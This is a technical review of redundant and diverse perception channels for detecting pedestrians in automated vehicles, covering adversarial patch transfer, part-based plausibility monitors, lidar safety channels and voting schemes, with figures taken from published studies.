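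Human annotators are more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by skipping half-hidden people. If half-hidden people make up 5% of the pedestrians, far fewer labels are missing than in these experiments, but every model variant learns the same mistake, so a vote cannot correct it. Neither study injected such faults, so their results probably overstate how well model variants protect against real labelling errors. A second set of annotators would help only if they also worked from different instructions.

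### Shared pretrained backbones

Two detectors trained on separate street images and labels may still have started from the same pretrained weights. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues used three detectors with different backbones (MobileNet, DarkNet53 and ResNet50) in their experiments, but all three backbones started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Shared pretraining on ImageNet could be a common cause of failure if ImageNet contains few examples of something important, such as people in wheelchairs seen from behind. Later training on street images may correct this weakness fully or only partly, and there is little direct evidence on how much of it remains. Developers could measure it by training one architecture twice from different pretrained weights and twice from the same weights, then comparing how often both models in each pair miss the same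 objects.

Replacing the backbone can change how a detector behaves. The two YOLOv3 detectors differed only in their backbone and had almost the same mAP on the street photographs, 43.5% and 43.3%. With damaged labels, the MobileNet version was clearly more robust on the street photographs and the DarkNet version on the X-rays. This difference in robustness does not show that they missed different objects.

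Running several full detectors takes time and memory, so Chan and colleagues suggest sharing one backbone among several heads, the parts that turn its output into boxes. This might be a sensible way to save computing time, but it weakens the protection against common-cause failures. If the backbone produces the same output for a half-hidden child as for an empty patch of road, no head can detect the child. Their other suggestion, several backbones with one head, avoids this problem but makes the head a shared cause of failure.

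### Adversarial images as a deliberate common cause

An attacker can try to create a common cause deliberately with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a detector miss or misclassify an object. Attackers often have no access to the network in the vehicle, so they design the patch against another network and rely on it to transfer, which means that it also works on networks it wasn't designed for. A patch that transfers between the two channels defeats the redundancy.

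*AdvSerial* (2026) measured how well patches that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras transfer between detectors. D-DETR, one of the detectors tested, uses a transformer, a different type of architecture from YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

| Patch designed against | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLO versions | D-DETR | 16–62% |
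| D-DETR | YOLO versions | 74–75% |

Two YOLO detectors would offer little protection here. Pairing YOLO with Faster R-CNN looks much better, at least against patches designed for YOLO. The figures for D-DETR show why developers have to test patches designed for each detector on the other. An attacker can choose which detector to design the patch against, so developers have to judge the pair by the higher success rate.

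Other attacks transfer better. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports successful transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) found that patches designed against older detectors also worked on RT-DETR2, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) spread changes over the whole image instead of using a patch, and reached success rates of 74% to 84% on three detectors not used to design the attack, compared with 16% for an older method. A low transfer rate may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a well-chosen pair of detectors.

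In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), adversarial patches designed against image classifiers reduced the mAP of five detectors by only 3 to 4 percentage points on their own, but by 16 to 21 points when combined with natural image noise. Much of the larger drop may come from the noise itself, which is also a shared cause of failure if both channels use the same camera.

Attackers usually design adversarial images by calculating the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the image increases the network's error fastest. If the gradients of two networks point in similar directions, the same change increases the error of both. Diverse networks can defend against this if their gradients point in different directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained groups of networks to have such gradients,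 which made the groups significantly more robust to transferred attacks. In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022), the first classifier gives the answer, and a second, deliberately different classifier is used only to flag an image as suspicious when the two disagree.

There are two main objections. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined three programs for recognising adversarial images and found that the combination was not much more secure than each one alone, because images that deceived one often deceived the others. The second objection is that attackers can design an image to deceive several networks at once. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) notes that such attacks have badly defeated existing defences, but still argues for groups of networks with weakly correlated errors.

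Despite these objections, diversity can still defend against attackers, but only those who know at most one of the channels. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* points out that attacks transfer more easily when any wrong answer will do than when the attacker needs a particular one. This is a problem for pedestrian detection, where the attacker may not care whether the network labels a person as a tree, a post or nothing at all. The experiments with these defences used classifiers, so it is unclear how much the defences would help a pair of object detectors. An alarm based on disagreement also fails if the patch hides the person from both channels, because their outputs then agree.

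## Detecting whole objects and detecting their parts

Model variants that detect whole persons in different ways may all have difficulty with a pedestrian who hardly looks like a whole person, such as a child behind a bumper. Developers can instead have the second channel detect body parts, such as heads and hands. This channel may miss different pedestrians from one that detects whole persons, because different methods can have difficulty with different scenes.

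Using different detection concepts requires a logical link between their outputs. A detected head implies a person, and a detected person should usually have at least one detectable part. If one channel detects a head where the other detects no person, at least one of them is wrong. A plausibility check is a program that looks for such contradictions.

A head nearly always belongs to a person, except on posters and shop-window dummies, but a real person often has no detectable part, for example when far away or under an umbrella. A part detector should therefore be better at exposing a whole-person detector's misses than its false alarms.

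### When parts are easier to find than people

A parked car changes the visible outline of a child behind it, but the child's head looks the same. The edge of the image may similarly cut off the legs of someone standing very close to the vehicle. A person who crouches or lies down also has an unusual outline, but their head and hands keep their shape. Hidden legs raised miss rates the most in the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, and a head detector should be much less sensitive to them.

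Whether a method detects the whole object or its parts first can matter too. In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif describe a safety system for a robot that brings parcels to a worker. It locates the worker's joints by three methods. Two use boxes around whole people, while the third starts with the visible joints and uses depth images to place them in space. Bermuth and colleagues point out that a method that needs a box first is more likely to miss a person completely when few joints are visible.

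In 1,100 labelled images of ten people, the two box-based methods located 99.6% and 99.3% of the people to within half a metre, and the joint-first method located all of them. But 11.1% of the joint-first method's detections matched no real person, compared with 0% and 0.7% for the others. It was also the only method with depth data, so the order of the steps may not explain why it located everyone.

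Detecting people by their parts is an old idea, but many systems merge the parts into a single result. *Part-Level Convolutional Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Yun, Jung and colleagues, 2018) first proposes boxes for whole pedestrians, then scores the head, torso and legs around each proposal and adds a weighted sum of these scores to the whole-body score. This can raise the score of a doubtful detection enough to keep it, but it doesn't create a second channel, because a clear head and missing legs produce one middling score that a plausibility check can't use to detect the contradiction.

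Any part detector has difficulty with distant objects. An adult's head is about an eighth of their height, so a pedestrian 60 pixels tall has a head about 8 pixels tall. A part detector will probably miss a distant pedestrian before a person detector does.

Darkness, blur and dirt on a shared camera can affect both whole-object and part detectors. In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues measured how image damage affects a classifier that recognises people by their parts. With a filter designed to make it robust to changes in light and colour, its accuracy for people was 87.4% on clean images, 75.2% with blur and about 65% with snow or camera noise. Without the filter, accuracy fell from 89.3% on clean images to between 33% and 35% for every kind of damage they tested.

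Mikriukov and colleagues found internal patterns for heads and legs in three person detectors, so person detectors may already depend on parts. A separate part detector may therefore rely on some of the same visual features and fail when those features disappear.

### How the part-based monitor works

Franziska Schwaiger and three colleagues kept the two outputs separate in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*. Their monitor receives a list of person boxes and a list of boxes for eight kinds of body part: head, torso, hand, foot, upper arm, lower arm, upper leg and lower leg. It then reports where the lists disagree. They compared three arrangements:

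- two separately trained person detectors, as a baseline
- a person detector and a separate part detector
- one network trained to detect both persons and parts

The monitor links a part to a person if enough of the part's box lies inside the person's box:

area(part ∩ person) ≥ α · area(part)

IoU would be unsuitable here because it can be low even when a part lies entirely inside the person box. For example, a head box of 24 by 24 pixels inside a person box of 60 by 180 pixels has an IoU of only 0.05. A person box with no linked part is a suspected false alarm, and a part with no linked person is a suspected miss. The limit α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between the two checks. Schwaiger and colleagues chose the values that gave the best results.

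Suppose an adult stands on the pavement, and next to them a child's head shows above the bumper of a parked car. Let α be 0.5. The person detector finds only the adult, while the part detector also finds the child's head, which covers 576 pixels. None of those pixels lie in the adult's box, so the monitor reports a suspected miss at the head's position.

If the child stands closer to the adult, so that 400 of the 576 pixels lie inside the adult's box, the overlap is 69%. The monitor then links the child's head to the adult and raises no alarm, although the person detector has missed the child. This blind spot matters in crowds and when children walk close to a parent.

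The table covers the other possible outcomes for the same street.

| Person detector | Part detector | Result of the check | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the child | Finds the child's head | Person confirmed | Yes |
| Misses the child | Finds the head, outside every person box | Suspected miss | Yes |
| Misses the child | Finds the head, mostly inside the adult's box | No warning | No |
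| Misses the child | Finds no part of the child | No warning | No, both channels have failed |
| Finds the child | Finds no part of the child | Suspected false alarm | No |
| Marks a litter bin as a person | Finds no part there | Suspected false alarm | Yes |
| Marks a litter bin as a person | Marks its lid as a head | Person confirmed | No |
| Finds nobody in a bush | Marks a twig as a hand | Suspected miss | No, the hand is a "ghost body part" |

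In the fifth row, the suspected false alarm is a correct detection, so a vehicle that discarded it would miss a real object. Using the check to add warnings is safer than using it to delete detections.

### What the factor of 9 and the 50% measure

Schwaiger and colleagues trained their detectors on 13,483 images from DensePose, a collection of COCO photographs with labelled body parts. They tested three architectures on 11,691 COCO images and on 2,971 images from Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs. For each arrangement, they calculated a net gain by counting the missed people whom the monitor flagged and subtracting the number of warnings that matched nobody. The last column shows the part detector's net gain divided by the second person detector's.

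| Images and architecture | Second person detector: misses flagged | Second person detector: false warnings | Part detector: misses flagged | Part detector: ghost parts | Ratio of net gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FCOS | 320 | 42 | 2,352 | 620 | 6.2 |
| COCO, YOLOX | 574 | 81 | 1,538 | 315 | 2.5 |
| COCO, Cascade R-CNN | 138 | 19 | 1,768 | 689 | 9.1 |
| Pascal VOC, FCOS | 97 | 17 | 621 | 250 | 4.6 |
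| Pascal VOC, YOLOX | 139 | 35 | 370 | 171 | 1.9 |
| Pascal VOC, Cascade R-CNN | 41 | 14 | 384 | 253 | 4.9 |

The paper's abstract describes this result as reducing missed people "by factors of up to 9". That factor is the ratio of two net gains for Cascade R-CNN on COCO, 1,079 with the part detector and 119 with the second person detector. It does not mean that nine times fewer people remained undetected. Among images in which the person detector had missed someone, the monitor raised a warning in only 33% to 44% with the part detector and 3% to 23% with the second person detector.

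Some of the flagged people had been partly detected. If a person box covers only someone's upper body, its IoU with the hand-drawn box can fall below 0.5, and the person then counts as missed. A foot detected outside the person box is enough to flag the miss, although a vehicle would probably have braked for this person anyway.

The main drawback is unnecessary warnings. The part detector led to a warning in about 3% to 8% of the images in which the person detector had missed nobody. At 30 images per second, 3% would be almost one unnecessary warning per second on average. These test photographs contain many people, so the rate on a road could be quite different, but a vehicle could hardly brake for every warning.

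The person detectors also missed many people under the test conditions, which left many for the part detector to find. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the average precision of the person detectors was above 97% on DensePose images, but only 27% to 41% on COCO and 57% to 68% on Pascal VOC. A better person detector would leave fewer misses for the part detector, and those would probably be harder to find. The smallest person box in training covered 2,247 pixels, or about 30 by 75, so the results provide little evidence about distant pedestrians.

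The 50% reduction in false alarms comes from training one network on persons and parts together, before the monitor is applied. With YOLOX, the number of false person detections fell from 968 to 516 on COCO and from 210 to 101 on Pascal VOC, where the reduction was 52%. The smallest reduction was 23%, for FCOS on Pascal VOC. These counts include badly placed boxes on real people.

Joint training had little effect on the number of images with missed people. With FCOS, the number of COCO images with at least one missed person fell only from 3,885 to 3,834, and with Cascade R-CNN it rose from 3,903 to 3,975. Schwaiger and colleagues do not settle whether false alarms fell because body parts belong to people or whether adding any other classes would have had the same effect. If any classes would work, developers could avoid the expense of labelling body parts.

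The monitor was much less useful as a check on false alarms. With a separate FCOS part detector on COCO, it correctly flagged 309 of 1,579 false person detections but also flagged 138 real people. With YOLOX on Pascal VOC, it flagged more real people (38) than false detections (22). This fits the weaker link between a person and a detectable part.

### How independent the part detector is

A single network that detects both persons and their parts takes less computing time than two separate networks, and it flagged more missed people in all six tests. With Cascade R-CNN on COCO, for example, it flagged 2,477 missed people, compared with 1,768 for the separate networks. Schwaiger and colleagues therefore recommend the single network for systems with limited resources.

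The single network is a poor choice for protection against common-cause failures. Both outputs come from the same weights, so a damaged weight or a faulty conversion can affect both. The published counts also suggest that checking for parts rarely exposes the network's own false persons. Of these, 96% to 99% had a matching part, compared with 80% to 93% when the part detector was separate. Shared weights may not explain the whole difference, because joint training had already removed many false persons and the remaining ones may be harder to expose. But if one misreading of the image produces both a false "person" and a false "head", the matching head is not evidence that the person is real.

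Separate networks can also have much in common. In this experiment, both came from the same toolbox and learned from the same photographs. DensePose adds body-part labels to COCO photographs, so if COCO's annotators skipped a half-hidden person, that person probably has no part labels either.

One advantage of the shared images is that they make the comparison cleaner. Since the baseline's second detector appears to have the same architecture and training images as the first, most of the difference between the pairs should come from detecting parts instead of persons. However, a retrained copy is also about the weakest baseline available. The experiment does not compare the part detector with a person detector that has another architecture and new training images, an option many developers would consider first.

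Finding more of the people another detector misses also does not prove a lower error correlation, which *Mitigating potential deviations* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov) calls the key factor in design diversity. Suppose a person detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians. A second person detector also misses 100, including 60 of the same people, so it finds 40 of the people the first detector missed. A part detector misses only 40 people, all of whom the first detector also missed, so it finds the other 60. The part detector is the more useful partner, but its error correlation with the first detector is higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.56.

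In this example the part detector helps because it is more sensitive. Developers might get the same benefit by lowering the second person detector's confidence threshold and accepting more false warnings. This is hard to rule out in the real experiment, because the part detector produced 4 to 36 times as many false warnings as the second person detector. A fairer test would adjust the thresholds until both detectors produced the same number of false warnings, then count the people each pair missed.

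The published figures suggest that the errors of the person detector and the part detector remain correlated. With FCOS on COCO, the separate part detector found a matching part for 99% of the people whom the person detector correctly found, but it led to a warning in only 44% of the images in which the person detector missed someone. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of images, and because a missed person's parts raise no warning if they lie inside a neighbour's box. Still, the gap is so large that many people who are hard to detect as a whole are probably also hard to detect by their parts.

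### Other questions for the second channel

Detecting body parts is one of several ways to change the detection concept, and the table compares others by the shared layers they can remove. A check that only examines the first detector's boxes can expose a false alarm, but it cannot find a pedestrian that detector missed.

| Second channel | Shared layers it can remove | Shared layers that remain | Can it expose a miss? |
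|---|---|---|---|
| Separate part detector | Definition of the task and labels; weights and architecture if developers change them | Camera, and often training images, framework and processor | Yes |
| One network for persons and parts | Definition of the task and some of the labels | Almost everything else, including the weights | Yes |
| Part check inside each detected box | Definition of the task, training images, labels, weights and architecture | Camera and the first detector's boxes | No |
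| Geometric check of 3D boxes | Definition of the task; also the camera and training data where the check uses only lidar | The first detector's boxes, and the camera for some checks | No |
| Part-prototype classifier | Architecture, and labels if it has its own | Camera and often training images | Only if it searches the whole image |
| Lidar obstacle detection without classes | Definition of the task, camera, preprocessing, training data, network and inference framework | Processor, unless it has its own | Yes |

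Keser and colleagues check each detected box with a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that can base its answer only on named features. Their program crops the box from the image, and a small network estimates whether the crop contains a head, arm, torso, leg or hand. For cars, the features are wheels, windows, headlights, doors and licence plates. A second small network receives only these estimates and chooses a class. If its choice differs from the detector's, the program raises an alarm, and an engineer can look up which parts were absent.

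The check was first trained on a separate dataset, Broden, which made it more independent of the detector but not very effective. On the driving dataset KITTI, it caught only 1% of a detector's false pedestrian detections. After further training on that detector's correct and incorrect boxes, it caught 95%, and 72% of its alarms were correct. But the further training used KITTI's images and labels, which the detector also used, so the check became less independent. Developers would probably also have to retrain it whenever they changed the detector.

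On COCO, the check flagged only 4% of roughly 3,000 person detections counted as false positives. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 of those it had accepted and found that most had been counted as false positives because of missing or inaccurate labels. Some were therefore real people, and the check was right to accept them.

A part-prototype classifier stores typical image patches, such as a face or a shoe, and compares new images with them. Engineers can see which stored patch matched, but the patches normally come from training images, so people who are rare in those images may have no good match. Fraunhofer IKS, the German institute where Schwaiger worked, lists prototype-based monitors as work in progress in *Dependable Person Detection*. There is little evidence yet on whether these monitors would miss different people from an ordinary detector. The institute's *Person and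 Object Detection* describes an extension of the part-based approach that combines body-part detection with depth analysis, motion analysis and several cameras, which could reduce the dependence on a single view.

Geometric checks use facts about the physical world. Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, check 3D boxes that a network has drawn around cars. A car should stand on the road, so they measure the gap between the bottom of the box and the ground and square it:

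E = (z − h/2 − g)²

Here z is the height of the box's centre, h is the height of the box and g is the ground level at that point, all in metres. For an upright box, a gap of 0.75 metres gives 0.56, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the program rejects the box. A gap of 0.5 metres gives 0.25 and passes this test. Other tests compare the tilt of the box with the slope of the road, the lidar points with typical car shapes, and the expected outline with one from a second camera network.

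The height, tilt and lidar shape tests need no further training, so they cannot repeat an error from the detector's training images. The outline test is less independent because it relies on a second camera network. If that network detects no car, the program treats the box as false, so a dirty lens could make it reject a real car. Vivekanandan and colleagues also found that lidar noise and motion could make real cars fail the shape test. They limited the check to cars within 30 metres. The full calculation took an average of 680 milliseconds per box, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres.

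One of their examples shows why a failed check should not always delete a box. The detector had labelled a truck as a car, and the check failed because the lidar points did not fit the shape of a car. The label was wrong, but the vehicle would still have to avoid the truck.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

The safety channel in *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) detects obstacles without classifying them, because a vehicle needs information about which areas are occupied, but not about what occupies them, to reach its destination without a collision. The channel only has to output the distance to an obstacle, within a known margin of error, and the line on the road that the vehicle must not cross.

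The paper's survey of four fatal crashes supports this choice. In three of them, the automated system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them, a failure that cannot occur in a channel that does not classify objects.

Perception Simplex keeps the ordinary driving software, including its neural networks, and adds a channel that applies fixed geometric rules to lidar data. The lidar measures points at increasing angles from the ground upwards, and the program calculates the slope between each pair of neighbouring points. Two points on a flat road, 1 metre apart and differing by 2 centimetres in height, give a slope of about 1°. If the next point is 10 centimetres further away and 50 centimetres higher, the slope rises to about 79°. The program treats a change of more than 10° as the start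 of an obstacle.

If the safety channel finds an obstacle that is absent from the driving software's list, the program checks whether the vehicle could hit it before stopping. If so, it brakes. Because the rules are fixed, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the lidar channel to detect it at each distance. The distance in turn determines a safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

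Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. For the simulated car, with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. This limit applies when the car detects an obstacle 75 centimetres tall, such as the back of another car, from about 21 metres away.

Bansal and colleagues tested the geometric rules on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Of the labelled obstacles far enough away for the main lidar, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. According to an automatic comparison, the rules detected 7,402 of them. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. In 153 cases the labels were inaccurate, and in the other ten the program had divided one vehicle into two obstacles. This is a good result, although many of the 7,565 must be the same objects in successive frames.

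In a simulator, they also removed a stationary vehicle from the driving software's list of objects. Below the speed limit, the safety channel prevented as many collisions as braking from the start would have, but there were more collisions above it.

The safety channel uses lidar and no neural network, so it avoids nearly all the shared layers that could make two camera networks miss the same child. It also runs in about 40 milliseconds on one core of an ordinary processor, so developers could give it separate hardware. However, it treats every solid object alike. A field robot with such a channel might stop for tall grass, and a car would not account for a child being more likely to move than a bollard.

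The guarantee also depends on the weather. According to a rule of thumb in the paper, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a range of 75 metres would shrink to 7.5 metres in haze and 75 centimetres in dense fog. The method needs a ground point in front of each obstacle, and in the Waymo setup the lowest beam of the main lidar reaches the ground 6.7 metres away. The method would therefore fail completely in dense fog.

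Even in clear weather, the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. A child who runs out from behind a parked car may appear well inside the stopping distance, and until then the parked car blocks both the lidar and the camera.

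## Comparing and combining the outputs

A camera network may report a clear road while a lidar channel reports an obstacle 20 metres ahead. Engineers use the term "voter" for the program that combines such reports into one decision, even when there are only two channels. Depending on the voter's rule, the same two channels can miss fewer or more people than one channel alone.

### Why bit-by-bit comparison fails

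In dual-core lockstep, two processor cores run the same program on the same inputs, and a circuit compares the results. A difference of even one bit indicates a fault. According to Caro Roca, Fornt Mas and Abella Ferrer (2023), carmakers have often used lockstep in microcontrollers to satisfy ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, which requires diverse redundancy at its highest integrity level.

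Lockstep works because two intact cores must produce identical results, which two intact detectors almost never do. One may draw a pedestrian's box 40 pixels wide with a confidence of 0.91, and the other 42 pixels wide with 0.88. Both are right, but a bit-by-bit comparison would report a fault in nearly every image. Rounding differences can cause the same problem when the same network runs in two frameworks.

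In 2024, researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center proposed comparing the outputs by meaning instead. Their paper, *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, argues that the correctness of a detector's output has to be judged "semantically", allowing for differences between correct answers. For two detectors, this means checking whether they report the same class of object in roughly the same place with enough confidence.

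The accompanying software, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), runs the detector YOLOv4 two or three times on altered copies of each image. By default, the confidence threshold and the IoU limit for removing overlapping boxes are both 0.5. The software also combines cars, buses, trucks and motorbikes into one class, "vehicle", so the outputs cannot differ on whether an object is a car or a truck.

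Users can merge the results by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. Suppose two runs give a pedestrian scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and the program applies the threshold after merging. If the average of 0.45 falls below the threshold but the maximum of 0.6 exceeds it, the program discards the detection when averaging and keeps it when taking the maximum, as it would under the affirmative rule.

### Running one network on altered images

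The Barcelona software can alter an image in 17 ways, including mirroring it, shifting it by a few pixels, rotating it slightly and adding noise. These alterations change the numbers inside the network but should not change which objects it detects. Before merging the detections, the program reverses any change of position. For example, if the image is 640 pixels wide, a person between pixels 100 and 140 appears between 500 and 540 in the mirrored copy, and the program moves the box back. Such a known link between a change in the input and a change in the output is called a metamorphic relation. Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues build redundancy on these relations in *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance* (2025).

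Altered images are useful when both runs share a chip. If a broken circuit affects the same multiplication in two identical runs, both can produce the same wrong result, and comparing them won't detect the fault. Altering the image changes the numbers being multiplied, so the errors will probably differ. The software can test this by injecting a fault into the same operation of every run.

According to the paper, the method should also help against the network's own inaccuracies, but this is less certain because every run uses the same trained weights. In Machida's experiment with handwritten digits, a network given altered copies repeated most of its original errors. Mirroring may help even less, since developers often train detectors to respond the same way to an image and its mirror image. Mirroring also cannot reveal a child hidden behind a bumper.

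### Keeping any detection or requiring both

Suppose each of two channels misses 2% of objects, with an error correlation of 0.5. The joint-failure formula gives the share that both miss:

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02² = 0.0102

Each channel misses 2% of the objects, and both miss the same 1.02%, so at least one channel misses 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.0102 = 0.0298 of them. A system that keeps any detection misses only the objects that both channels miss, about 1.0%. A system that requires both channels to agree misses about 3.0%, which is more than either channel misses alone.

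| Error correlation | Missed if the voter keeps any detection | Missed if the voter requires both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 2.98% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |

Making the channels more diverse improves the results in the middle column and worsens those in the last. If a developer makes the channels more diverse but keeps a voter that requires agreement, the system will miss more people.

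The effect on false alarms is the opposite. Suppose each of the two channels raises ten false alarms in 100 hours of driving, and five of these are common to both. If the vehicle brakes when either channel reports an object, it brakes needlessly 15 times. If it brakes only when both channels agree, it does so five times. With more diverse channels that share only one false alarm, it brakes needlessly 19 times under the first rule and once under the second.

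How much needless braking is acceptable depends on the vehicle. A field robot at walking pace loses a few seconds each time it stops needlessly. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and if this happens often, the driver may switch the system off. One compromise is to slow down when only one channel reports an object and brake hard when both do. In the first example, the vehicle would then slow down instead of stopping in ten of the 15 needless stops. But it would also slow down, rather than brake hard, for the 1.96% of real objects that only one channel finds, so it has to slow down enough to stop in time if the object is real.

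### What a third channel adds

When two channels disagree, comparing their outputs does not show which is right. A train or farm robot can stop when this happens, but stopping is risky for a car in fast traffic and impossible for an aircraft in flight. A third channel allows a majority vote, so the system can keep operating when one channel fails or gives an absurd output.

A majority is less helpful against misses. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), cite a formula for the probability that at least two of three channels are wrong:

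F = 3αp(1 − α) + α²p

Here p is the error rate of each channel, and α is the chance that another channel is also wrong when one is. In the example, p is 0.02 and α is 0.0102 / 0.02 = 0.51. F is then 0.0202, so three channels with a majority vote miss slightly more than a single channel.

To see why, suppose that all the misses come from a small group of difficult pedestrians, and that each channel independently has about a 50% chance of missing any one of them. The majority then also has about a 50% chance of missing each one, so voting doesn't reduce the miss rate. If the misses overlap differently, for example because some pedestrians are nearly impossible for every channel to detect, the majority's miss rate may be as low as 1.0%. That is still no better than two channels whose voter keeps any detection. The third channel's main benefit is removing most false alarms without the 3.0% miss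 rate of a two-channel system in which both must agree.

Neither comparison nor majority voting catches identical wrong answers, because a comparison finds no disagreement and two wrong channels outvote a correct third. Misses are particularly hard to catch because two detectors that miss the same child both output nothing for it, whereas two networks that misread a road sign may give different wrong answers, as in the experiments by Chan and colleagues.

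### Three networks on a railway

Jaß and Thomas (2025), in *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, combined three networks that find the track ahead of a train. An automated train needs to know where the track is to work out which objects are in its way. The networks label every pixel as track or background, which makes voting easier than with bounding boxes, because boxes must first be matched between networks.

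The networks have different architectures but were trained on the same images. One of them, WCID, is deliberately small, with about 500,000 weights. The full dataset contained 15,519 images, and the 2,328 test images all came from videos of one Norwegian railway line.

Jaß and Thomas compared two voting methods. Maximum confidence voting uses the complete output of whichever network has the highest confidence. It picked the best of the three outputs for 56.9% of the images and the worst for just over 10%. In one tunnel image, a network found no track and had a confidence of 1.0, so the method chose its output over those of the two networks that had found parts of the track. This was the only such failure in the test, although each network was wrong with high confidence on five to ten images.

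Pixel majority voting labels a pixel as track if at least two of the three networks do. It did better than the best single network on 32% of the images and better than the middle one on almost 85%. It was worse than all three on only 13 images, and there the IoU with the hand-drawn track fell by at most 0.01. In one example, all three networks marked some false track to the left of the real track, but in different places, so the vote removed it.

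Most of these gains must be small, because two of the networks already had an IoU above 0.98 on more than half of the images. A warning signal based on disagreement may be more useful. Jaß and Thomas multiply the combined output's confidence by the average IoU between the three networks' outputs. Suppose the confidence is 0.95, two networks overlap with an IoU of 0.9, and the third has an IoU of only 0.3 with each of them. The average IoU is 0.5, so the confidence drops to 0.475. That is below their limit of 0.56, so the train should slow down or stop.

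This calculation needs no hand-drawn track, so it can run while the train is moving. The individual networks' confidence scores were often too high, while the adjusted scores followed the actual quality much more closely. But if all three networks make the same mistake, their outputs overlap closely and the score barely changes.

The limit of 0.56 is hard to justify as a safety setting. Jaß and Thomas plotted the average quality of the accepted outputs and the share of images accepted, and chose the point where the curves cross. The crossing point does not show that an undetected error and an unnecessary stop are equally bad. They also chose the limit using the same images they tested on, most of which show simple scenes.

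### Voting in simulated driving

Better outputs do not necessarily prevent collisions, because the vehicle also has to react correctly. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator. A car using one, two or three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector followed other vehicles along a single lane. To imitate memory faults or an attack, they replaced weights in a randomly chosen layer with random values between −100 and 300. They ran each combination ten times.

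| Networks | Damaged networks | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | 0 |
| One | One | 9 |
| Two | None | 0 |
| Two | One | 6 or 7, depending on the networks |
| Two | Both | 9 |
| Three | None | 0 |
| Three | One | 0 |
| Three | Two | 5 or 7, depending on the networks |
| Three | All | 8 |

With three networks, the car tolerated one damaged network in all 20 runs, although the true collision rate could still be as high as 14%. With two networks, one of them damaged, it usually crashed. The voter produced an output only when both networks agreed, and without an output the car did not update its speed or steering. The car was already moving close behind another vehicle when the run started, so it kept going. In these runs the first collision came at around frame 65 on average, earlier than with a damaged network running alone, where it came between frames 89 and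 119.

The two networks exposed the fault by disagreeing, but the car crashed because it was not programmed to brake when they disagreed. These results are therefore a poor argument against two-channel systems, though they give a good reason to specify what the vehicle does when the voter cannot choose an output.

The experiment also provides little evidence about diversity. Undamaged networks never caused a collision, so there were no shared misses for a vote to correct. Three identical copies might have tolerated one damaged network just as well, but the study did not test them.

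### Restoring damaged networks

A majority vote works only while most of the networks are intact. In a 2025 study, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues added a mechanism that regularly reloads one network from a safe place in memory, even if it seems to be working. A damaged network that still produces output on time may be harder to notice than one that has stopped responding.

They tested this in CARLA on eight routes, with five runs per route, each about 30 seconds long. A network became compromised after 8 seconds on average. The system reloaded one network every 3 seconds, and each reload took half a second on average. None of the 40 runs ended in a collision with the regular reloading, compared with 33 without it. On one route they also tried longer intervals, and collisions occurred in one of five runs at 5 seconds, two at 7 seconds and three at 9 seconds.

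Reloading probably looked more effective than it would be in practice, because the mechanism gave priority to compromised networks with a probability of two thirds. A real system that cannot recognise a compromised network has to choose at random, and if one of three is compromised, it will pick that one only a third of the time. Reloading also reduces the number of available networks. With one half-second reload every 3 seconds, the system has only two networks for about a sixth of the time.

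In the same study, two networks had a higher calculated reliability than three. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues trained three classifiers on German traffic signs and used their error rates to model a system in which networks become compromised and recover. With regular reloading, reliability was 92.0% for one network, 96.7% for two and 95.3% for three. Without it, the figures were 84.8%, 94.4% and 90.3%.

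Two networks do so well because the voter skips the decision when they disagree, and the model does not count a skipped decision as an error. The published error rate of 6.3% and α of 0.44 imply that two intact networks would disagree on about 7% of the signs. This may be acceptable for a vehicle that can wait for the next image, but perhaps not for one that has to decide immediately.

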